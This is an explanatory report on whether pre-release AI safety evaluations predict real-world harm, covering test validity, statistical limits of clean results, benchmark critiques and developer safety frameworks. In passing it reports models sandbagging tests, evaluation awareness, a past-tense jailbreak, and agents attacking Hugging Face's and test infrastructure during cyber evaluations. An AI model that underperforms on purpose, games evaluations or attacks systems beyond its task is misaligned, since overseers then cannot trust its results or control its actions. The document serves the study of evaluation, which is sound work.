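# Whether pre-deployment AI evaluations predict real-world harm, and how post-deployment data could test them

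## Tests before release, harm after it, and what it means for one to predict the other

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models, the trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test them to help decide whether to release them and with what restrictions. A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that the developer or someone else runs before release to inform this decision. The practice assumes that a model with worrying results would do more harm after release than a model with reassuring ones. Few researchers have checked this assumption, because they would need to link test results to records of harm, and different people hold the results and the records.

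### Who tests models, for what, and with what consequence

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. In biology and chemistry, they often measure uplift, which is how much more a person can accomplish with an AI system than without it. Behaviour evaluations (much of the literature says "propensity") measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives, flatters or goes beyond its task. Safeguard evaluations test a model's protections, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests and the filters that screen its output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack a model and adapt to how it responds, which can expose flaws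 that a benchmark would miss.

Developers run many of these tests themselves, and governments run others. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, its parent body), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The centre's NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now carries the new name. According to the page, the centre's remit includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities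 that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before and after release. Developers often provide these models with safeguards reduced or removed. Such tests measure what a determined user might extract from a model without its full safeguards, but they do not predict what will happen when ordinary customers use the finished product.

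Nonprofits and private firms also test models, often with little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI to have five business days with OpenAI's Astra model but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio disclosed this under a voluntary standard, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

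A developer that finds strong hacking or biological skills in a model may make the model refuse certain tasks for the general public. One that finds lying or unauthorised action may disclose it, fix it and test again, or delay the release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Governments have paid less attention to their own testers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the federal government nor developers have a legal duty to heed the American centre, whose evaluations seem to have had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to block Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic.

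### From a test score to a harm

The path from test to injury has four stages: the test score, the model's behaviour in deployment, a harmful event, and harm to someone. Suppose a chatbot that answers health questions scores well on a set of medical questions before release. After release, a man with chest pain describes his symptoms, and the chatbot attributes them to indigestion. He is having a heart attack, but he stays at home instead of calling an ambulance, and the delay does damage that prompt treatment would have prevented. Each stage may fail to predict the next, so harm may follow a good score or fail to follow a bad one.

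A benchmark score may be faulty. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by shortcuts, while patients asking for medical advice don't provide answer choices. On the safety benchmarks in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and changing the format could reverse the models' ranking.

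Even when a test score is sound, a model may also behave differently in deployment, because companies adapt models and users ask questions that no tester wrote. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were nearly the same as those of the original models. Another study they cite, in a medical setting, found clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions with models that had done well on benchmarks.

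Bad advice causes harm only if somebody acts on it. The man or his wife may call an ambulance anyway. He may also misread sound advice and stay at home. If he follows bad advice to stay at home and the pain turns out to be indigestion, he comes to no harm, though the advice was just as bad. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm or broke set limits. An event that could have become an incident but did not, like this one, is a near-miss.

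The harm an answer does also depends on who is asking. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models and had a fourth model rate their safety on a seven-point scale. Without information about the user, the rater gave the answers 5, "safe". When it also saw a profile of a highly vulnerable user, who had several problems at once, such as chronic illness, isolation and low income, it gave the same answers 3, "somewhat unsafe". Adding more of the user's circumstances to the question did not fully close the gap. The researchers did not formally validate the rater against human experts, and no real patient acted on the advice, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

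Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system, its use or its effects after deployment, and it can cover any link after the score. Outcome data are narrower. They record what happened to people, organisations or property through the use of a deployed system, rather than what the system said or did. A chat log would contain the remark about indigestion, but only the man, his family or his hospital could report what happened to him afterwards.

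### Three things that prediction can mean

Predictive validity is how well a test result predicts a later outcome measured independently of the test. The term comes from psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI and distinguish it from other kinds of validity, including content validity (whether a test covers the relevant cases) and construct validity (whether it measures the concept it is meant to measure). In their account, validity depends on both the test and the claim its score is used to support. A high mark on medical exam questions is decent evidence that a model will answer similar questions well, but much weaker evidence that patients who rely on the model will come to no harm.

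Anyone who calls a test predictive must say which outcome it predicts and in what sense. The test might correctly rank models from safest to most dangerous, forecast whether the rate of some harm will rise or fall when a new model comes out, or forecast the rate itself. In an example with invented figures, a developer asks each of three models 500 hard health questions, and someone later counts their unsafe answers in real use.

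| Model | Unsafe answers on the test | Conversations with an unsafe answer in real use, per 100,000 health conversations | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 500 (2%) | 20 | 100 |
| B | 25 of 500 (5%) | 25 | 200 |
| C | 50 of 500 (10%) | 400 | 25 |

The test ranks the three models correctly but overstates every rate, by a factor of between 25 and 200. Some overstatement is to be expected from hard questions, but no single correction will remove it because the factor differs between models. B's rate is two and a half times A's on the test, though the two are nearly equal in use. C's rate is twice B's on the test and sixteen times B's in use.

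A hospital that wants the safest of the three needs only the ranking. A developer about to replace C with B wants to know whether unsafe answers will become more or less common, and the ranking is a good guide to that as long as the users and their questions stay the same. If B attracts sicker people with harder questions, unsafe answers could become more common after the switch even though B would have done better than C with either group. Judging whether A is safe enough to release requires its rate of unsafe answers. Calibration is the agreement between forecast rates and the rates later observed.

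Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast a new model's behaviour by giving it the openings of real conversations with an earlier model. They score their forecasts separately on direction and on rate, and treat calibration as the most ambitious standard because well-calibrated rates also give the direction. The behaviour they forecast is still two steps removed from harm to a person.

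Calculating a rate of harm also requires a measure of exposure, which is separate from the test. Exposure is the amount of use, counted in conversations, tasks or users, and the rate is the number of harms divided by it. If C handles one million health conversations and B handles 40 million, C gives unsafe answers in 4,000 of them and B in 10,000. B is the safer model, with a rate of 0.025% against C's 0.4%, but it looks worse if only the counts are compared.

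Ascertainment is the share of real harms that somebody detects and records. If doctors record one chatbot-related injury in ten, the recorded rate is a tenth of the true one. A reporting law that raised the share to two in ten would double the recorded rate even if the number of injuries stayed the same.

### Frequent, rare and unprecedented harms

A test may predict some kinds of harm and not others. Frequent, mild harms, such as misleading answers that waste somebody's afternoon, suit testing best because failures appear in a test of ordinary size and enough cases occur after release to compare with the prediction.

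Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how fast this advantage fades as harms become rarer. Suppose a model produces a certain harmful output at either rate *p* or half that rate, and it passes *n* independent trials without a failure. The probability of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n* at the higher rate and (1 − *p*/2)^*n* at the lower one. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a measure of how strongly the result favours the lower rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and a *p* of 1 in 100, the clean result is about 14 times more likely at the lower rate. Someone who began with even odds should end up about 93% confident that the model has the lower rate. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is only 1.3, and confidence rises from 50% to 56%. At 1 in 100,000, confidence barely changes. Even 100,000 clean trials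 cannot double the odds if *p* is below about 14 in a million.

Tests that better distinguish dangerous models from safe ones can provide more evidence with fewer trials. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts for a harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, whatever its success rate. These calculations address only sample size. A large benchmark can still fail two further requirements from Kaur, that test inputs resemble those in deployment and that a model's good results extend beyond the particular prompts tested.

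Rare and severe harms, such as a death after bad medical advice, are also hard to study after release. If one conversation in ten million ends that way, a year of complete records may contain only a handful of cases, too few to distinguish a good forecast from a lucky one.

Unprecedented harms have no past rate to start from, and there may be no test for them because nobody has thought of the failure yet. For example, researchers have got past models' safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense, which Bengio and colleagues cite as a failure that is difficult to anticipate. Williams and colleagues therefore check coverage as well as direction and rate, by looking after release for any important kind of misbehaviour that was missing from their list. For a catastrophe that has never happened, such as someone starting a pandemic with a model's help, an evaluation may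 show that a model can assist with some of the steps, but there are no outcomes to calibrate a forecast against.

### The dispute

People who work on evaluation disagree about how much of this chain a test can cover. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure the results mean much outside the test settings. Other evaluators worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. However, Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit Transluce considers evaluation results some of the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models, and Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current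 systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue a long-term goal. Kaur argues that tests can establish some safety claims but not others, and that one can calculate in advance which. Part of the disagreement is about what the tests are for. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a release decision. A test can be useful in that cycle if it exposes a fault in time, even if its score does not predict how many people will be harmed.

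## The case that tests before release say little about harm

Some critics of pre-deployment evaluation think the tests are badly made. Others argue that even a perfect test of a model alone would leave out most of the causes of harm, because harm arises from the model, the person using it and the circumstances of use together.

### Safety outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, one has to specify a context "before we can even meaningfully ask an AI safety question". Their first example is a phishing email, which might tell an office worker to click a link because a deadline is close. The text reads like an ordinary work email, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. The only way to guarantee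 that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write any emails.

Their other examples have the same structure. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, and a model couldn't refuse those without also refusing legitimate biologists. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

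If the prompts in a refusal test state a criminal purpose and real criminals leave it out, a model can refuse every test prompt and still write phishing emails for criminals. Its score is then almost useless for predicting how much phishing it will assist.

The essay is mainly about misuse, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They leave aside people's reliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they think studying the model makes sense. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Testing whether a model produces such outputs comes close to measuring the harm itself.

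Narayanan and Kapoor still want red-teaming, but as an early warning. Testers could find out, for instance, whether a model can already automate a whole cyberattack, from scanning a victim's social media to hiding the traces. Defenders could then prepare, mostly with tools outside the model, such as email scanners. Developers have little incentive to run such tests well, because they might discover a use they cannot prevent and would then have to admit that they were releasing the model anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead the work.

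Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. He was writing about where to intervene, not what an evaluation score predicts. A developer may have good reason to train a model to refuse dangerous requests even if nobody can predict how many injuries this will prevent.

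### What users do with an answer

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from misuse to ordinary use. They distinguish a system's immediate outputs (first-order effects) from the longer-term consequences of people using it (second-order effects). A benchmark can show how often a system gives the most accurate answer, but finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work requires studying people at work. In their view, the biggest weakness of benchmarks is arguably that they leave out how people interpret and act on outputs. Over-reliance, for example, is hard to provoke with a benchmark task because it is something users do.

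Schwartz and colleagues recommend combining red-teaming with field testing, in which people use a system under realistic conditions. Red-teamers would look for failures, and field tests would show how often these occur in regular use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that safety research should study people using the models and measure uplift. Both are position papers that give reasons to expect a gap between scores and outcomes but don't measure one.

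*Safe for Whom?* measures how a user's circumstances affect a safety rating. Kempermann and colleagues gathered 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money and used language models to turn them into general questions, six for each of eight themes, such as managing debt. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, and o3, another OpenAI model, rated the answers.

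The rating fell most for highly vulnerable users, by two points. For users of medium vulnerability, it fell by about one point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For users of low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly. A rating made without a profile was therefore about right or slightly too low for some people, but far too high for those most likely to come to harm.

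Kempermann and colleagues then asked whether users would close the gap by saying more about themselves. For each theme, 100 regular users of language models ranked 14 personal facts by how likely they were to mention them, and ten professionals ranked the same facts by their importance for safe advice. The two groups largely agreed, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five facts on health themes and 3.75 on financial themes. Adding five facts to the question raised the rating for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating the judge gave without seeing the profile. Even this improvement is uncertain, because what people type when they are worried may differ from what they say they would disclose.

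The drop appeared for all three models. If knowing the user lowers every model's rating by a similar amount, a test without that knowledge will overstate how safe each model is for a sick and isolated person, but it may still identify the safest model.

### What follows from the missing causes

Harm depends jointly on the model, the user and the setting, but a test of the model either leaves out the user and the setting or holds them fixed. A score therefore cannot determine how much harm a model will do, though it may still carry some information about it. Doctors measure blood pressure even though age, smoking and luck also affect whether someone has a stroke, because among otherwise similar people those with higher pressure have more strokes. The title of Vishwarupe (2026), *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, makes this more careful claim,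 since "alone" leaves open that such evaluation could help when combined with other evidence.

To conclude that tests reveal little about harm, a critic needs a third premise. One candidate is that differences between users and settings affect harm far more than differences between models do. Another is that users and settings change with a model's score in a way that offsets the benefit of a better score. For instance, a hospital might give patients direct access only to the model with the best score, and mistakes would do more harm there than in an office. Reasoning about causes can't confirm or rule out either possibility. Researchers have to measure how much the causes missing from the tests matter, and the answer may depend on what is being compared.

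### Faults in the tests themselves

All this assumes that the test measures the model correctly, which Bengio and colleagues doubt. They attribute what they call the "evaluation gap" to three limitations. The first is that many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they are meant to measure. They point to undisclosed datasets, improvised procedures, unvalidated metrics and multiple-choice questions that allow shortcuts. In experiments, some models have also underperformed on tests, a pattern known as sandbagging. The second limitation is that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in use, as with the models trained to sound warm. The third is that testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail.

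Red-teaming avoids some of these problems, but according to Bengio and colleagues, its results can vary with the team's composition and instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools. A team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little time or access.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and the real tasks they perform reliably. Most of this evidence, though, concerns how well scores predict a model's behaviour, not the harm that follows. The 300,000 medical interactions that Bengio and colleagues cite show what models told people, but not what happened to those people afterwards. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it difficult to assess how well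 current safety practices reduce risk. Without outcome data, neither developers nor critics can show whether scores predict harm.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 benchmarks for faults. They searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, along with a preprint library, for papers that mentioned a benchmark and a term such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". After checking the abstracts by hand, they coded the benchmarks in batches. New patterns stopped appearing at 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure. Two authors first tested the coding scheme on ten benchmarks. The whole team then divided the set, and a second author checked each assignment.

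This procedure is better for finding kinds of fault than for estimating how common each is, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. Some of the counts are so lopsided that this imprecision matters little. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. Another 33 search for new forms of a risk that researchers already expect. Five cover problems well documented elsewhere in machine learning that safety testers tend to overlook, and two look for behaviour that nobody has foreseen.

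Their second finding is that for 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of responses that pass or fail, which counts a rude remark and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinctions.

The third finding is that benchmark scores measure harm only indirectly. A benchmark turns an idea such as "toxicity" into a set of prompts, then turns the model's responses into a number. Halving that number may not halve anyone's exposure to harm. Yu and colleagues found that 143 benchmarks (68%) use single exchanges, although people often talk to chatbots at length. Only 79 (38%) tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

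### From a test score to an estimate of risk

Yu and colleagues also propose a way to supply some of the missing causes. They start from the share of harmful requests that a model refuses on a benchmark and multiply the remainder by the prevalence of such requests in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They take the refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real interactions with chatbots.

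| Type of request | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

(The paper's main text swaps some of the figures for violence and sexual content. These follow its appendix.)

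We can check the critics' third premise in one case. The model's failure rate on the benchmark is about nine times as high for sexual content as for self-harm (19.4% versus 2.2%), but requests involving sexual content are almost 120 times as common. Prevalence is therefore a better guide than the test to which type of failure is more common in use, as the critics would expect.

Comparing models gives the opposite result. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 36.5% of the benchmark's requests for sexual content, which works out to 3,766 failures per 100,000 queries, 3.3 times the figure for Claude 3 Haiku. The prevalence is the same for both models, so the whole difference comes from their test results.

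That comparison holds only if the two models serve similar users and refuse real requests about as often as they refuse test requests. The formula assumes the second condition, which is one of the points in dispute. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and that doubling the failure rate on extremist requests might more than double the harm.

Their next example estimates the annual copyright liability, in dollars, of a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send about ten queries a day. On a benchmark called HarmBench, GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright-related attacks. Yu and colleagues multiply this rate by the share of queries that are such attacks (1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (0.2%), the number of queries a year (about 3.65 million) and the average damages ($31,591). The result is on the order of $10,000 a year.

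Only the first of these five factors comes from a safety test, and some of the others are rough stand-ins. The 1% covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards for any purpose, because no reliable figure exists for copyright alone. The 0.2% comes from comparing all new federal copyright cases in the United States with all the takedown notices in a public database, whether or not AI was involved. Yu and colleagues offer the calculation to illustrate their method, not as a forecast. It also shows why it is hard to estimate harm from a test score, since each factor they add to the score adds its own error.

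In a third example, Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the threshold for a good response 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for the OpenAI model, mainly because the researchers assigned 59% of use to OpenAI's platform and 3% to Anthropic's. The burden figures estimate exposure to poor responses, weighted by severity, and the study did not count actual injuries. The 14-fold difference would matter to a health agency deciding which company to inspect first, but not to a parent choosing between the two chatbots, because a chatbot's popularity doesn't make its answers worse.

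### Whether a poor test is better than none

Testing whole systems, with their tools and users, would include more of the causes of harm that narrow tests leave out, but the results may be harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. She said that moving from a model to a system, and then to several interacting systems, adds sources of variation that affect the result.

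Evaluators also have little time for broader tests. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said that other factors matter too, such as what a model is used for and who gets access to it, and that it is hard to tell at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient.

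David Manheim accepts much of this criticism in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*. He adds that newer models have often seen the test questions during training, and that developers "teach to the test" even when the questions haven't leaked. But he thinks that trusting evaluations and ignoring them are both mistakes. People who ignored them have confidently declared tasks to be beyond AI and then been proved wrong. Even a bad evaluation gives some information, he argues, and policymakers who reject it will commonly end up deciding with no evidence at all.

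Manheim's examples are about what AI can do, so his reply works better against the claim that tests reveal nothing about models than against the claim that they reveal little about harm. There is some evidence that tests can also help predict how models behave in use, which is a step between capability and harm. Williams and colleagues found that their simulations gave useful information about rates of misbehaviour in real use, even when they built the simulations from public conversations instead of a company's private logs.

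A poor test can also be worse than none. Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can create a false sense of security, and a developer that mistakes a good score for proof of safety might remove a safeguard it needs. Manheim thinks evaluations are most informative when readers understand what was tested, but he concedes that many AI companies publish too little for that. He also argues that even accurate information is worthless if it changes nobody's decision, so companies need rules, set by themselves or by law, for how to act on results.

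## The case that tests are useful without forecasting harm

Several large developers have already written rules for acting on test results. These rules rest on a more modest claim about testing than critics suppose. On this view, a test for a dangerous capability needs to show whether a model could help cause severe harm, not how much harm it will do, and to show this early enough for the developer to add safeguards before such harm occurs.

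The argument depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Kaur calculates that if releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, a developer should delay unless the probability that the model is unsafe is below about 1%. Following this rule is right even if it delays many models that would have done no harm. The developer needs to know whether the probability is above or below that threshold, but doesn't need a calibrated rate of harm.

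### How a result becomes a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure behind the safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developer lists the ways a model could cause harm and designs proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Testers then try hard to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If the model can do them, the developer takes some action, such as withholding the model until the risk is addressed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise describes a capability threshold as a trigger that requires the developer to add protections and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

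OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this procedure to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if someone can describe a plausible path to such harm and build tests whose results closely follow the potential for it. The harm must also be immediate or irreparable, and it must not have been possible in the same way with the tools of 2021. This last condition excludes most harms that have a past rate on which to base a forecast. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote, which says that experience with deployed models is an important guide to existing risks, but that new risks may call for safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

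Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. In cybersecurity, one way to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

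On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. It had not finished testing, but as a precaution it restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored the model's reasoning during training and testing, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

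OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the later tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI had planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

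None of this evidence concerns how many people will attempt attacks with Astra or how many will succeed, and OpenAI didn't need to know that to act. However, its own leaders decided both that the model had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough. Part of the delay was also caused by an actual event. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The thresholds may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August.

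### What a trigger assumes

A trigger doesn't require a forecast of harm, but it still relies on predictions about capability. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, name three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model lacks dangerous capabilities.

Testers must have thought of every relevant way to cause harm. The proxy tasks must be necessary steps in the dangerous task, so that a model that fails them cannot complete it another way. Testers must also have tested the model at its full ability, because a model that fails with poor instructions or without the right tools may succeed for a more skilled user.

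Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three when the danger is a person misusing the model. Experts can study what malicious people know and try, and developers can give testers more than the public gets, such as a version of the model without safety training. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often have limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous.

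When the danger is a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions. The model might find a route to harm that no human has considered, or one that doesn't require the skills in the proxy tasks. It might also underperform on purpose. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should use methods that overcome deliberate underperformance, or make a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

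A developer that wants to stop before it creates a dangerous model has to assume more. It looks for precursors, lesser capabilities that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions for this case. Three apply the assumptions above to future threats and precursors. The other four are that the dangerous capability cannot arise without the precursors, that the gap between them is wide enough for testers to notice, that testers track everything that makes models more capable, and that they can turn this into accurate forecasts.

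Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that the tracking was the only one of these four that might be feasible, especially if regulators required developers to report honestly. Nobody could predict the size of the gap or be sure it existed. Forecasters might earn trust through a track record, but they had none, and there might be too few generations of models to build one before models became dangerous.

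They conclude that regulators should make developers publish and defend these assumptions, with outside experts checking the reasoning, and should halt development if the defence is inadequate. They support running evaluations even where nobody can justify the assumptions, because the results are still informative. They object only to treating the results as proof of safety.

### What a clean result proves

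A positive result is often easy to interpret. For example, if a model breaks into a hardened browser during a test, we know it has that ability. A result with no failures is harder to interpret, and decisions to release a model often depend on such results.

If a model gives harmful answers to a fraction *p* of prompts, the probability that *n* independent prompts produce none is, again, (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

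(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174, for 520 prompts. It falls to 0.14%, or one in 701, for 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest test set Kaur reviewed.

If the true rate were above the bound, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A rate of 0.57% would mean 5,700 harmful answers in a million similar requests.

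The same calculation applies to other kinds of test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. If Astra's result came from 100 independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 1,000 tests, the limit would be about 0.3%.

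The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A model could pass a benchmark while failing on almost every prompt of a kind that the benchmark rarely includes. This comparison covers ordinary use. The benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

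The bound also assumes that prompts are independent, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten, with a slight correlation (0.1) between results within each group, they carry about as much information as 274 independent prompts, and the bound rises to roughly 1.1%.

Developers don't always publish enough for readers to make these corrections. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and counted prompts rather than responses, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response. Across nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

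### When a clean result is stronger evidence than a failure

Kaur's comparison between a failure rate of *p* and half that rate also works for a test with a single failure. A clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of

[(1 − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*)]^*n*

If exactly one of the *n* prompts produces a failure, the result favours the higher rate by a factor of

2 × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^(*n* − 1)

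The 2 is there because any one failure is twice as likely at the higher rate. The rest of the expression pulls the other way, because the remaining prompts were clean. The two results carry equal evidence when *p* is about 0.69/*n*. For 520 prompts, that is 0.133%, or one in 750. These are the factors for several values of *p*:

| Higher rate *p* | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
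|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 for the lower rate | 6.8 for the lower rate |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 for the lower rate | 1.8 for the lower rate |
| 1 in 750 | 1.4 for the lower rate | 1.4 for the higher rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 for the lower rate | 1.5 for the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 for the lower rate | 1.95 for the higher rate |

A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result at failure rates below one in 750. Above that rate the clean result is stronger, which Kaur offers as an answer to people who consider benchmarks worthless. In the top two rows, though, even a single failure favours the lower rate. For example, a model that failed one time in 100 should have produced about five failures in 520 prompts, not one. The two results support opposite conclusions, with the clean result stronger, only at rates between about one in 750 and one in 375.

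Rare harms require impractically large samples. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520. The developer described earlier considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay. If it starts with even odds that the model has the higher failure rate, it needs a test with no failures that favours the lower rate by 100 to 1. This takes 915 prompts if *p* is one in 100, 9,204 if it is one in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

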